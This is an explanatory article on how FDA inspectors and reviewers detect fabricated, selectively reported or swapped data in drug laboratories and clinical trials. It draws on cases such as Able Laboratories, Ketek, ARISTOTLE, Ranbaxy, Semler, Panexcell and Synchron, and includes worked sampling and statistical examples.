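Some of the warning signs on the FDA's list suggest that a firm invented data, such as correction fluid on an original record, backdated stability results, results for tests that nobody did, and results taken from another batch. Inspectors should also ask whether the site can make the drug at all, since the firm may be using an undeclared "shadow factory". Other signs suggest that the firm selected favourable data. An analyst may have tested one sample several times without good reason, or adjusted a vaguely written method until the data passed. The firm may have kept certain batches out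 of the stability programme so that their failures would not appear in the application, or its files may mention a failed bioequivalence study. When inspectors find a discrepancy, they have to identify the people involved, establish what those people did or failed to do, and determine whether the firm withheld data it should have reported.

### Factual and contextual integrity

Under the FDA's definitions, information has factual integrity if it is original and corresponds directly to what the firm submitted. The agency's example is a chromatogram whose peak area gives the assay value (the measured amount of active ingredient) in the application's summary sheet. Contextual integrity requires the surrounding records to support the submitted information. The FDA's example is a sequence of injections that includes all the samples analysed and shows no failing values. Missing batch or test records,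 or an unexplained loss of ingredients from stock, can put contextual integrity in doubt.

A hypothetical drug must contain 95 to 105 percent of its labelled dose, and the application reports 99.2 percent. The inspector finds the chromatogram, recalculates the value from the peak and also gets 99.2, so the figure has factual integrity. She then opens the instrument log and sees that the analyst injected the same sample three times, with results of 94.1, 94.3 and 99.2 percent. The data fail the contextual test because the laboratory reported only the passing result and never investigated the two failing ones.

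The two discarded results agree to within 0.2 points, and the reported result, 99.2 percent, is almost five points higher. If any of the three needs explaining, it is the reported one. Reporting only the mean would not have been honest either, because the mean is 95.9 percent, which passes, and a reader would not know that two of the three injections had failed.

The FDA's term for repeating a test until it passes is "testing into compliance". It works because all measurements vary a little. Suppose a batch contains 94 percent, a pass requires at least 95, and measurements are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of one point. A single test has about a 16 percent chance of passing. An analyst who keeps the best of three results has a 40 percent chance, and one who keeps the best of ten has an 82 percent chance. Each passing result would be a real measurement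 with a real chromatogram behind it, so an inspector who checked only factual integrity would accept it.

### When may a laboratory discard a result?

A laboratory can have a good reason to set a result aside. The analyst may have weighed the sample wrongly, or a leak in the instrument may have spoiled the injection. In the example, a leak would justify setting aside the first two results if the pressure log showed it during those injections and the maintenance records showed a repair before the third. Other samples from the same period should then also be suspect. If they all look normal, the explanation is much less believable.

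The internal rules of Able Laboratories, a generic drug manufacturer that collapsed in 2005, are an example of the paperwork involved. FDA (2005), the Form 483 from the inspection that exposed the company, cites these rules because Able's staff had not followed them. A failing result required an investigation, which had to begin before anyone retested. The chemists had to write down in advance how many retests they would do, so that they could not stop at the first pass. Either a second chemist had to do at least 60 percent of the retests, or two chemists who had not produced the original result had to do all of them. The laboratory had 30 working days to finish.

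Able did investigate a failed dissolution test of slow-release methylphenidate tablets, a treatment for attention deficit disorder, and blamed the analyst's technique. The inspectors did not accept this explanation. Neither the investigation file nor the analyst's notebook contained evidence of a mistake. Able had no record of completing the corrective measures it had promised, and nobody had checked the same analysts' results for other batches. A laboratory that invalidates a result has to show what went wrong, so blaming analyst error without evidence is not enough.

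### Approve or withhold

In the hypothetical case, the inspector would list the unreported results on Form 483. The FDA gives the lead inspector two business days after the visit to report any concerns. The official who manages preapproval inspections has up to 20 business days to recommend approving the application or withholding approval. The office that assesses manufacturing then makes the final recommendation on the site.

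The FDA can withhold approval if a firm fails to report adverse test data without proper justification, misrepresents data, cannot make the drug, or obstructs the inspection. It can also withhold approval if the batches tested in people differ greatly from those planned for sale. A firm can still get approval before it finishes validating full-scale production, because it has until the first sale to finish.

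The firm can often recover by correcting the problems, sometimes after another inspection. In one of the FDA's examples, inspectors find that an ingredient factory's raw data are unreliable because staff omitted some results, overwrote others and repeated tests until they got a pass. The reviewers then decide whether the application needs more data or new studies. In another example, inspectors find dissolution results that the firm never submitted, and the reviewers use them to make the applicant change the dissolution standard that every future batch has to meet. If inspectors see a pattern of unreliable data, they consider extending the inspection to drugs already on sale, and if those are affected too, the FDA may apply its Application Integrity Policy.

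### Able Laboratories

Able Laboratories, a New Jersey company, made generic drugs, including heart drugs, psychiatric drugs and painkillers. *Do You Understand the FDA's Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections?* (McDowall, 2019) counts seven preapproval inspections of Able that found no evidence of falsification. That count is McDowall's rather than the FDA's, and a retrospective by the chromatography magazine LCGC (2025) mentions only "several". *Guess Who's Coming to Inspect R&D?* (McDowall, 2023) explains that the inspectors had examined paper printouts but not the electronic records.

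An employee in Able's quality-control laboratory eventually told the local FDA office what was happening. McDowall writes that inspectors arrived the next day. Four inspectors took part, and the dates on the Form 483 add up to 29 days of inspection between 2 May and 1 July 2005. They compared the printouts with the electronic files. Their advantage over the earlier teams was that an insider had told them there was something to find.

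The FDA inspectors found that when a result fell outside the limits, Able's analysts routinely reprocessed the data or retested, and reported only the passing result. The table gives four of the many examples on the form.

| Product | Test | Limit | First result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atenolol (blood pressure) | Dissolution of one tablet after 3 months | At least 85% | 30.9% | 102.8% |
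| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen (pain) | Propoxyphene content of one tablet | 85–115% | 117.8% | 104.2% |
| Diphenoxylate and atropine (diarrhoea) | Atropine content after 21 months | 80–120% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Prochlorperazine suppositories (nausea) | Unknown impurities after 12 months | At most 0.2% | 0.56% | 0.14% |

Able also released nitroglycerin tablets, which patients put under the tongue during an angina attack, after a result changed from 75.8 percent to 101.5 percent.

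LCGC Europe's *How Able Are You?* (2007) reconstructs the laboratory's usual procedure. The laboratory first reinterpreted the existing chromatogram. If that did not produce a pass, it analysed the same sample again, and if that also failed, it took a new sample. According to the Form 483, some staff also swapped vials and pasted new headers onto chromatograms to make the injections appear to be in sequence. One analyst kept changing the recorded weight of a sample until its drug content came out right. Entering a lower weight gives a higher content because the calculation divides the amount of drug found by the sample's weight. Because the original records had been falsified, even a careful check of the paper records could have reached the wrong conclusion.

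Some of the failing results may well have been laboratory mistakes. One powder sample apparently contained 238.5 percent of the intended propoxyphene and 218.9 percent of the intended acetaminophen. An error in preparing the sample seems at least as likely as a powder that really contained that much of both drugs. But Able had not investigated, so it had no grounds for preferring the later, passing results.

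The omissions also influenced an FDA decision. In March 2004 Able asked for permission to stop testing whether the ingredients of its propoxyphene painkiller were evenly mixed. It supported the request with results for a series of batches, but left out the initial failures for 12 of them. The FDA agreed in September. Its reviewers had seen only passing results, so they had little reason to insist on the test.

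### How the electronic records exposed Able

Able's chromatography software had kept the results that its staff left out of the notebooks. According to LCGC Europe, each time an analyst reprocessed a file, the system saved the new result under its own identifier and added an entry to the audit trail, without overwriting earlier results. An analyst who tried three sets of settings left three results. The inspectors could follow the sequence from the first measurement to the reported one. If the software had saved only the final result, they would have had to recreate the original settings and repeat the calculations.

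Able's quality unit had never reviewed the audit trails before releasing batches. The problem involved the head of the department as well as junior staff, whom better training might have helped. SEC (2007), a notice from the Securities and Exchange Commission, reports a settled case against Shashikant Shah, Able's vice-president for quality control, quality assurance and regulatory affairs. The regulator alleged that he had sold Able shares over 16 months in connection with a scheme to conceal quality problems. Shah later pleaded guilty to a felony. In a company like this, an audit trail is useful only if someone outside management can read it.

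Audit trails also cannot show whether a figure that someone typed or wrote by hand was ever measured. The inspectors found one set of apparently invented measurements by comparing the records with old tablets. A batch record for a painkiller containing hydrocodone had given the wrong range for tablet thickness, 0.308 to 0.358 inches, and somebody had corrected it by hand. A data sheet for the batch recorded 60 tablets between 0.330 and 0.334 inches thick, well within the wrong range. In June 2005 testers measured tablets that Able had kept from the batch, and these fitted the corrected range. The inspectors concluded that they had no assurance the original measurements were accurate. Someone appears to have written down figures to fit the misprinted range.

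### The collapse and the new inspection programme

Able stopped manufacturing in May 2005 and recalled all 3,184 batches it had on the market. Pink Sheet (2006) counted 45 Able products among the 254 in the FDA's recall listings for that year. The company had withdrawn at least five generic drug applications by July, and Pink Sheet's *Able Labs To Withdraw Seven ANDAs; Data Integrity Concerns Cited* later put the number at seven. Returning to the market would have taken up to 18 months, so Able abandoned its plan to reorganise and looked for buyers. It had filed for bankruptcy by October.

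Prosecutors described a much longer deception than the inspectors could have established in two months. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jose Concepcion*, a charge against a quality-control supervisor, dates the conspiracy from about 1999 to January 2005. The conspirators allegedly aimed to win approval for new generics and to keep selling failed batches. By August 2007, six people from the quality-control department had pleaded guilty. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that their plea agreements described a "secret project", directed from the top of the company, to forge laboratory notebooks for FDA approvals. The FDA debarred the former vice-president in its order *Shashikant Shah* (2012). He and three colleagues received five-year bans, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA disbars 4 quality control execs from defunct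 Able Laboratories*.

McDowall attributes the next major change in the inspection programme to the Able case. The FDA rewrote the programme in May 2010 and put it fully into effect two years later, after training its inspectors to examine electronic systems. The new version had three objectives, including the data integrity audit. The agency added more detail on laboratory violations in 2019 and an objective on commitment to quality in 2022. McDowall thinks the 2022 objective addresses a cause of the trouble at Able, where he says managers expected every batch to pass and threatened to dismiss staff if one didn't.

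He also reports that the FDA has cited more laboratories for data integrity problems since 2012. This does not necessarily mean that more laboratories are cheating, because inspectors now open files that earlier inspectors did not.

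## How are clinical-trial data checked?

The FDA checks clinical trials through its bioresearch monitoring (BIMO) programme. A trial of a new drug may run at hundreds of hospitals and doctors' offices, each of which keeps its own patients' charts. Doctors and nurses record the data while treating patients. An inspector at a factory laboratory usually finds the raw data in one place, but the raw data of a large trial are scattered across its sites, so the FDA has to choose which sites to visit before its inspectors can choose which records to read.

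### Choosing the sites

The FDA may approve a drug without inspecting any trial site. Its Office of Scientific Investigations (OSI) oversees these inspections. Alfaro (2024), who works in OSI, explains in *FDA’s Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs* that the agency usually asks for a visit when the drug's active ingredient is new, or when the company wants to sell an existing drug at a new dose, to a new group of patients or for a new illness. Major departures from the protocol (the written plan of the trial), serious adverse events, and signs that someone learned which patients were getting the drug can also lead to a visit. On average, inspectors go to two or three sites per protocol.

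Applicants supply much of the information the FDA uses to choose which sites to inspect. For each pivotal study (one that supports the main claims of safety or effectiveness), FDA's *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of NDA and BLA Content* (2024) calls for tables of all sites and contractors, the protocol with its amendments, and the case report form. Applicants must also send each patient's data, listed by site, and a dataset summarising each site's characteristics and results. In the past, applicants often used their own formats, which slowed inspection planning. The standard format becomes compulsory in December 2026, 24 months after the FDA issued the guidance.

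OSI staff enter the site summaries into a scoring tool. According to Alfaro, it ranks sites by enrolment, effectiveness results, complaints, the numbers of serious adverse events and protocol deviations, and the time since the last inspection. The staff then consider factors the tool doesn't capture, such as how much one site contributes to the trial's main result, or whether the sponsor has shut a site down.

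The scores depend heavily on what the sponsor submitted. A doctor who invents ordinary-looking patients, with average results and few deviations, may get a low score. Her enrolment would be harder to hide, because inventing patients is worthwhile only if she invents many.

### Comparing charts with the submitted data

The FDA gives its inspectors a separate set of instructions for trial sites, compliance program 7348.811. The details below come from the FDA's *Clinical Investigators and Sponsor-Investigators* (2008). The agency has since revised the program, and *FDA Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) and 21 CFR Part 58 GLP Device Guide* (Chen, 2026) dates a later edition to July 2020. Alfaro's more recent account includes the same core comparison.

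Inspectors try to give sites little notice of a visit. They bring the sponsor's listing for that site and compare three versions of each patient's data: the source documents, the case report form and the listing. The source documents may include office notes, hospital records and laboratory reports. If all three versions agree, the site and the sponsor copied the data correctly. If the source documents and the form agree but the listing differs, the data changed after leaving the site.

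The table shows the main comparisons, with hypothetical examples from a trial of a heart drug.

| What inspectors check | What they compare | A discrepancy they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The protocol's entry criteria with the patient's history and laboratory results | The protocol excludes people with severe kidney disease, but the chart shows that the patient has it |
| Endpoints (the outcomes the trial measures) | The original measurement with the form and the listing | The nurse wrote a blood pressure of 152, and the listing gives 142 |
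| Adverse events | Visit notes and hospital records with the events the site reported | The chart mentions a night in hospital for fainting, and the form does not |
| Protocol deviations | The visits and tests the protocol requires with those in the chart | The patient missed two heart traces, but the site reported no deviation |
| Dropouts | Patients who left, and their reasons, with what the site told the sponsor | The chart says she left because of nausea, and the form says she moved away |

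FDA also asks inspectors to find out who corrected entries on the forms, and why. If a site has about 25 patients or fewer, inspectors read every signed consent form. At larger sites they read a representative number, and read more if they find a problem.

These comparisons can't expose a doctor who invented the chart before copying it onto the form, because her documents will all match. Inspectors therefore look for records that someone else made, or that the doctor made for another purpose. The FDA's list includes appointment books, sign-in logs, screening lists and correspondence. Inspectors must also check that the records show every patient was alive and available for as long as the site says they took part. An invented patient's chart can match the submitted data even though the appointment book shows no visit. In the FDA's terms, such data have factual integrity but lack contextual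 integrity.

### At the sponsor or CRO

The sponsor or its CRO can still introduce errors after a form leaves the site, so inspectors also visit the company. Under FDA's *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021), they examine data handling, adverse event reporting, electronic records, supplies of the experimental drug, and how the company chose and supervised its sites.

In a drug trial, a sponsor can transfer duties to a contract research organization (CRO) only in writing, and any duty missing from the agreement stays with the sponsor. A CRO that neglects a duty it has taken on faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor. An inspector who finds that nobody followed up a suspicious site therefore needs the contract to know which company is responsible.

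Sponsors and CROs send monitors to the sites during the trial. The monitors' reports are useful to the FDA because they were written while the trial was running, often long before any inspector arrived. If a monitor reported missing charts in March and the company submitted the site's data in September without comment, the problem involves the company as well as the site.

### Who decides what a discrepancy means?

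Under the 2008 instructions, inspectors are not to evaluate the study's science. If an inspector finds an unreported hospital stay, she documents it and copies the records, but she does not decide whether the drug is still safe. That depends on how many similar events occurred in each treatment group across the whole trial, and she has seen the records of only a few dozen patients at one site.

Inspectors from the FDA's Office of Inspections and Investigations write the report and propose a classification. The Office of Scientific Investigations (OSI) decides the final classification after reading the report, the evidence and the site's reply. OSI also advises the doctors and statisticians reviewing the application on whether they can rely on the data. It passes on serious findings during the inspection so that the FDA can inspect other sites, visit the sponsor or ask the company for more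 information.

Alfaro describes a case that shows how the offices divide the work. In a late-stage, double-blind trial, a doctor examined each patient and scored ten aspects of the illness from 0 to 6. The protocol required the doctor to enter the scores on an electronic device before the patient received a three-hour infusion. The device recorded when each entry began. On one day, two infusions ended at 12:30 and 12:40, but the doctor began entering those patients' scores at 12:45 and 12:52.

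The doctor said the examinations had taken place before the infusions. The clinical investigator, who was responsible for the trial at that site, said the doctor had entered the scores from memory. There was no record of the earlier examinations. The device had not broken down, and nobody had used the paper backup. The inspectors had reason to doubt that anyone could remember ten scores for each of two or more patients for at least three hours. They also found that the doctor had entered some patients' scores under another doctor's login. This mattered because the examining doctor was not supposed to have access to other information about the patients, such as their side effects.

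The problem was in the time stamps and logins, so the scores on the device could have matched those in the application perfectly. OSI classified the inspection as Voluntary Action Indicated, the middle of three classes, and recommended a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under a different assumption about the doubtful data. The classification reflects how well the site followed the rules, so even a site that avoids official action can have data that reviewers should test before relying on them.

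### How many records should an inspector read?

Inspectors may not have time to read every chart at a large site, so the FDA may send a sampling plan with the assignment. According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's older instructions, a plan generally sets the minimum number of patients whose records the inspector must read to have a high probability of detecting any problem at the site.

Suppose a site has 40 patients and the records of 4 are false. An inspector picks 10 records at random and reads them. She misses the fraud only if all 4 false records are among the 30 she leaves unread. The chance of that is

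30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

so she has a 70 percent chance of finding at least one. If she reads 20 records, the chance of missing all four is

20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 ≈ 0.05

and her chance of finding at least one is about 95 percent. For a site with N records, of which m are false, an inspector who reads n at random finds at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

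where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a.

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 9 of the 40 records were false, an inspector who read 10 would find nothing wrong about 5 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that she recognises every false record she reads. If 4 of the 40 were false and she recognised only half of the false records she read, reading 20 would give her a 69 percent chance of finding at least one, instead of 95 percent.

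A good hint about where to look helps an inspector more than reading extra records. Suppose the clinic's appointment book shows it was closed on certain days, but 15 of the 40 patients have visits recorded on those days. If all 4 false records are among these 15, an inspector who reads 10 of the 15 has a 99.6 percent chance of finding at least one. If she picked records at random from all 40, she would have to read more than 20 to have the same chance. If the hint is wrong and the false records are all among the other 25 patients, she finds none of them.

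She can no longer use her sample to estimate how common false records are at the site. On average, 27 percent of her 10 records will be false, compared with 10 percent at the site, because she chose records that looked suspicious. If she had picked them at random, the share of false records would on average equal the share at the site, although any one sample of 10 could be well off. An inspector who wants both a good chance of finding fraud and an estimate of how much there is can read the suspicious records and add a separate random sample, then calculate the rate from the random sample alone.

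The choice of sites follows the same arithmetic and matters even more, because inspectors visit so few. In a hypothetical trial with 100 sites, 5 of them fraudulent, three sites picked at random would include at least one fraudulent site only 14 percent of the time. If a scoring tool put 4 of the 5 among the 20 riskiest sites, and the FDA picked its three at random from those 20, the chance would rise, but only to 51 percent. And because the FDA picked the sites for their risk, it couldn't use the share of inspected sites with problems to estimate the share across the whole trial.

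### Recalculating the result without a suspect site

When the FDA finds serious violations at a site, it can reject all of the site's data, an action it lists alongside proceedings to disqualify the doctor. Reviewers then need to know whether the trial's conclusion still holds without that site's data. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 patients take either a drug or a placebo, and reviewers count how many improve.

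| Patients included | Improved on the drug | Improved on placebo | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 250 of 500 (50.0%) | 210 of 500 (42.0%) | 8.0 points (1.8 to 14.2) |
| Suspect site only | 32 of 40 (80.0%) | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 50.0 points (31 to 69) |
| Everyone else | 218 of 460 (47.4%) | 198 of 460 (43.0%) | 4.3 points (−2.1 to 10.8) |

The suspect site treated only 8 percent of the patients, but without it the interval includes zero and the trial no longer shows that the drug works. This is mainly because the site's results favored the drug more than the other sites' did, not because fewer patients remain. If the site's results had matched those of the original trial as a whole, removing it would have left a difference of 8 points and an interval from 1.6 to 14.4.

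Removing a whole site's data is usually safer than removing only the patients whose data look suspicious. Many trials randomly assign patients to the drug or the placebo within each site, so the two groups remain comparable when a site is removed. Removing individual patients may upset that balance. For instance, if doctors kept poorer records for patients who were doing badly, and more of those patients were on placebo, removing the poorly documented patients would make the placebo look better than it was.

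Reviewers should also decide which sites to remove based on the inspectors' findings, before seeing how the removals affect the result. Otherwise, a company could keep removing sites until the drug looked effective, or a sceptic until it looked ineffective. Removing a large site can also leave too few patients for a clear answer. Chen gives the example of a device company that has to recruit more patients or start again because the FDA has excluded a disqualified doctor's data.

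The calculation covers only the sites the reviewers know about, so a result that still holds without one bad site may depend on others that nobody visited.

### Ketek: the advisers who were not told

Ketek (telithromycin) was an antibiotic made by Aventis. In 2001 the FDA's outside advisers wanted more evidence about its safety, including possible liver damage, and the company ran Study 3014. About 1,800 doctors enrolled more than 24,000 people with sinusitis, bronchitis or pneumonia, who were randomly assigned to Ketek or a standard antibiotic, amoxicillin-clavulanate. Patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking.

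The site with the most patients was a doctor's practice in Gadsden, Alabama. It enrolled more than 400 people, and Aventis paid the doctor $400 for each. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had worked for the contract research organization that monitored the site, told a House of Representatives subcommittee in 2008 that the practice had enrolled over 1 percent of the town's adults. Nobody had dropped out, and some patients had apparently joined when the office was closed. She had reported her concerns before the FDA inspected the site.

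The inspectors went there in October 2002 and found evidence of fraud. The doctor later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Inspectors also found serious violations at other sites.

In January 2003, the FDA presented Study 3014 to its advisory committee without mentioning the problems with its data. David Ross, who had reviewed the drug for the agency, describes the meeting in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007). The members, unaware of the problems, voted 11 to 1 to recommend approval. The FDA explained that it couldn't discuss a continuing investigation. That may be a good reason not to name a suspect, but it is a much weaker reason to ask a committee to judge a study without telling its members that the data were in doubt. The FDA could have left the study out of the meeting or postponed the vote.

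The FDA later decided not to rely on Study 3014 and approved Ketek in April 2004, using other trials and reports from countries where the drug was already sold. After reports of severe liver injuries, some fatal, the FDA withdrew two of the three approved uses in February 2007. The withdrawal does not prove that the fraud had hidden the injuries.

Recalculating the result without the Alabama site would have done little to make the study reliable. The site had less than 2 percent of the patients, so removing it would hardly have changed any average. But Aventis ran the trial to look for rare harms, which required every site to report them. About 12,000 people took Ketek. Even if none of them had suffered a serious liver injury, the true rate could have been as high as roughly 1 in 4,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A few unreported cases at other sites could therefore have changed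 the conclusion, and reviewers cannot recover cases that the sites never recorded.

### ARISTOTLE: one result survived and another did not

The ARISTOTLE trial compared the blood thinner apixaban with an older one, warfarin, in people with an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Granger and colleagues published the results in *Apixaban versus Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (2011). The double-blind trial included 18,201 patients at 1,034 sites in 39 countries. A stroke, or a clot elsewhere in the body, occurred in 212 patients on apixaban and 265 on warfarin, and the rate was 21 percent lower with apixaban (p = 0.01). The death rate was 11 percent lower (p = 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance).

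While the FDA was reviewing the application, it learned that people involved in the trial had altered patient records at a site in China. Reviewers therefore had to consider the results without the doubtful data. The finding on strokes held up. However, *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), a study by the journalist Charles Seife that used FDA inspection documents, reports that the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant without the patients from the Chinese site.

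On a rough calculation from the published figures, removing one or two deaths from the warfarin group, and none from the apixaban group, is enough to push the p-value for deaths above 0.05. For strokes and clots, about 15 would have to be removed. A reader of the 2011 article could have made this calculation without seeing any patient's chart, and would have known that the claim about deaths depended on nearly every site's records being right.

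An effect can lose statistical significance without disappearing. Removing two patients would hardly change the best estimate of the difference in deaths, and a p-value of 0.051 is almost the same evidence as one of 0.047. The altered records are therefore weak evidence that apixaban does not save lives, but a better reason to state that benefit less firmly than the benefit for strokes.

In June 2012 the FDA declined to approve apixaban until the companies behind it supplied more information about how they managed and verified the trial data. It approved the drug that December without asking for a new trial, and the US label states that patients on apixaban had a significantly lower death rate than those on warfarin.

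## How were later fabrications discovered?

In most of the large cases since 2005, FDA inspectors seem to have had a hint before they found proof. Employees of Ranbaxy and Cetero came forward. At Semler, the evidence was a spreadsheet on the company's server. The laboratories Panexcell, Synchron, Synapse and Raptim had submitted measurements with patterns that different people's bodies would be very unlikely to produce.

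### Employees who came forward

Dinesh Thakur was a manager at Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs. In 2004 he gathered evidence that the company was inventing test results. He resigned, wrote to the FDA in 2005 and filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2007, which the court kept sealed while the government investigated.

In 2008 the FDA issued an import alert warning that Ranbaxy had repeatedly broken the manufacturing rules, according to *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever* (Gaffney, 2013). The next year the agency applied its Application Integrity Policy to one of the company's factories, and in 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts in May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur first wrote to the FDA. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (Eban,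 2013) reports that the court unsealed the whistleblower suit on the same day. The penalties were $150 million in the criminal case and $350 million in the civil case, according to a notice from the health department's inspector general, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (HHS-OIG, 2013).

Some of the false statements concerned stability tests. Ranbaxy reported running tests several months apart, but it had run some of them on the same day or within a few days of each other. Even if each result was genuine, together they showed almost nothing about how the drug aged. To discover this, someone had to compare the reported dates with those in the laboratory's own records. Ranbaxy also kept selling an acne drug for 13 months after it had failed a stability test, according to a law firm's summary, *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*.

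Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) notes that Ranbaxy's Indian parent responded that the conduct had happened several years earlier and that its current managers had cooperated fully. The delay is awkward for the government too. Thakur could tell the FDA what to look for, but investigators still needed records that would stand up in court, and Ranbaxy kept selling other drugs in the United States while they worked.

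Cetero Research, a contract laboratory in Houston, is the earliest entry on Ren's list of laboratories that the FDA has warned applicants about. An employee's complaint started that case as well. In 2011 the FDA announced that Cetero's records listed technicians as doing laboratory work when they were not on the premises, in at least 1,900 instances. An inspector who compared only concentrations and chromatograms would have had no reason to check who was at work.

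### The spreadsheet at Semler

FDA inspectors visited Semler Research, a contract laboratory in Bangalore, between 29 September and 9 October 2015. On its server they found a spreadsheet listing substituted blood samples. For one study, the file paired each volunteer numbered 41 to 60 with a lower-numbered one (41 with 10, 42 with 16, 43 with 23). The FDA concluded that the study's blood-level data were invalid. It also found signs that staff had substituted samples in two other studies and might have diluted some.

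In its reply that October, Semler acknowledged that the server held a spreadsheet documenting the substitutions. *A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes a later lawsuit in which Semler said it now believed someone had planted the file. Semler also cited an independent audit that had found no manipulation.

The company also suspected that the inspectors had known about the file in advance. According to Redica Systems, a consultancy that analysed the complaint, a Semler employee saw an inspector looking at a photograph of a computer screen. The photograph showed the path to a folder called "DUMP", which the inspectors could not yet open. Redica Systems thinks the inspectors had a definite idea of what they were looking for, because their team included two specialists in electronic laboratory records.

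If an insider did tip them off, he could have been an honest whistleblower or, as Semler claimed, a rogue employee. The submitted data can be used to decide between the two, because someone who only planted a list of volunteers on a server could not have made those volunteers' blood-level curves match.

In April 2016 the FDA told applicants to repeat the studies Semler had run for them (*Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*, 2016). The World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also acted. *CRO Semler smacked with WHO, FDA letters citing data manipulation* (Padma and Zou, 2016) reported that some Indian drug companies might have to repeat expensive trials.

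### Upside-down ratios and matching curves

In the April 2026 talk, Ren explained how the FDA's generic drug office looks for swapped samples in the data it receives. One bioequivalence study had two groups of volunteers, who took the drugs a week apart at the same clinic. The peak blood level on the generic was 2.86 times the level on the original in volunteers 1 to 30, but only 0.32 times in volunteers 31 to 86.

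One divided by 2.86 is 0.35, so the second ratio is almost the reciprocal of the first. The average peak concentrations show the same pattern.

| Volunteers | Generic | Original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 1,342 | 416 |
| 31 to 86 | 465 | 1,094 |

If the labels in the second row are swapped, the two groups look much alike. One product's average peaks are between about 1,100 and 1,350, and the other's are between about 400 and 500. (The ratios 2.86 and 0.32 are geometric means, so they differ somewhat from the ratios of these averages.) A different meal or a warmer week might raise or lower everyone's blood levels, but it would hardly reverse the products' order by the same factor.

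Ren's office suspected that someone had switched samples between the groups during dosing, collection or analysis. The ratios alone could not show that anyone had done so on purpose, because a clinic that gave one group the wrong tablets by mistake would produce similar figures. The two ratios also do not cancel out in this study, because the second group is larger. Weighted by number of volunteers, they average about 0.69, well below the lower limit of 0.80.

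Pairs of volunteers from different groups had curves of blood level over time that overlapped almost exactly, which was harder to explain as a mistake. People absorb and clear a drug at different speeds, so their curves normally differ in height, in the timing of the peak and in how fast they fall. If staff accidentally swap two volunteers' samples, each curve ends up under the wrong number, but neither curve is duplicated. Two copies of the same curve suggest that the laboratory measured one person's blood twice and reported it under two numbers.

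Measuring the same blood twice can also produce upside-down ratios. Suppose a volunteer has a peak of 150 on the generic and 100 on the original, a ratio of 1.5. The laboratory measures her samples again under another volunteer's number, with the labels exchanged. That volunteer now appears to have a peak of 100 on the generic and 150 on the original, a ratio of 0.67. The geometric mean of the two ratios is

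√(1.5 × 0.67) ≈ 1

If the laboratory does this for half the volunteers, a generic that is far too strong looks equivalent to the original.

An unusual drug might produce odd curves without any fraud. Ren's office therefore used other companies' applications as controls, and found that studies of the same drug at other laboratories did not have these patterns. It also ran its software on every application with studies from the suspect laboratory, which Ren calls Site A, and examined repeat analyses and discrepancies between reports.

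One comparison used the test results and the number of volunteers, not the shape of the curves. Some products had failed the bioequivalence test at another laboratory with many volunteers, then passed at Site A with fewer. Chance can cause this once or twice, but a product that really is equivalent should pass more easily with more volunteers, because a larger study gives a narrower confidence interval (four times as many volunteers roughly halve its width).

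Inspectors from the FDA's Office of Study Integrity and Surveillance also found a notebook at Site A that listed pairs of volunteers with nearly identical curves. Statistics can show that a set of figures is very unlikely to be genuine, but they cannot show who knew. The notebook was evidence that somebody at the laboratory had been keeping track of the pairs.

### Panexcell and Synchron

In the same week of November 2019, FDA inspectors visited two unrelated Indian contract laboratories, Panexcell in Navi Mumbai and Synchron in Ahmedabad. At each, they asked staff to split a study's volunteers into two groups by volunteer number and recalculate the results. The table shows the ratio of the generic drug's peak blood level to the original's.

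| Laboratory | First group | Second group | Whole study (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panexcell | 71% (volunteers 1–12) | 142% (13–24) | 100.5% (86.9 to 116.3) |
| Synchron | 136% (1–41) | 74% (42–72) | 103.5% (90.3 to 118.6) |

Both studies passed overall, but every group failed on its own. A reviewer who recalculated only the overall interval would have found no arithmetic errors.

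Panexcell told the FDA that the drug's levels varied a great deal and that such a split could occasionally happen by chance. Estimated roughly from the published intervals, the gap between Panexcell's two groups is more than seven times its standard error, which would happen by chance less than once in a million studies. An analyst who noticed the pattern afterwards could have split the 24 volunteers at any of 23 places, but the probability is still below 1 in 100,000 after allowing for this. The FDA also had concerns about eleven other Panexcell studies.

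In the Synchron study, the FDA found 16 pairs of volunteers with nearly identical curves. Synchron objected that the concentrations within each pair differed. The FDA replied by applying the firm's own rule for measuring the same blood sample twice, under which two results agree if they are within a set percentage of each other (the general standard is 20 percent). Most points on the paired curves met that rule, so they looked like repeat measurements of the same blood.

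Each of the 16 pairs joined one volunteer from the first group to one from the second. With 41 and 31 people in the groups, about half of all possible pairs have one person from each. If the resemblances were unrelated coincidences, the chance that all 16 pairs would be split this way would be about 1 in 70,000.

Inspectors also found a notebook at Synchron, among loose, uncontrolled papers, and the FDA's letter shows how they tied it to the study. One page listed 14 of the 16 pairs, without a study number or date. Beside the last pair somebody had written "B.F.", which the firm took to mean "batch failure". The only failed batch in the submitted data was the one that included those two volunteers' samples.

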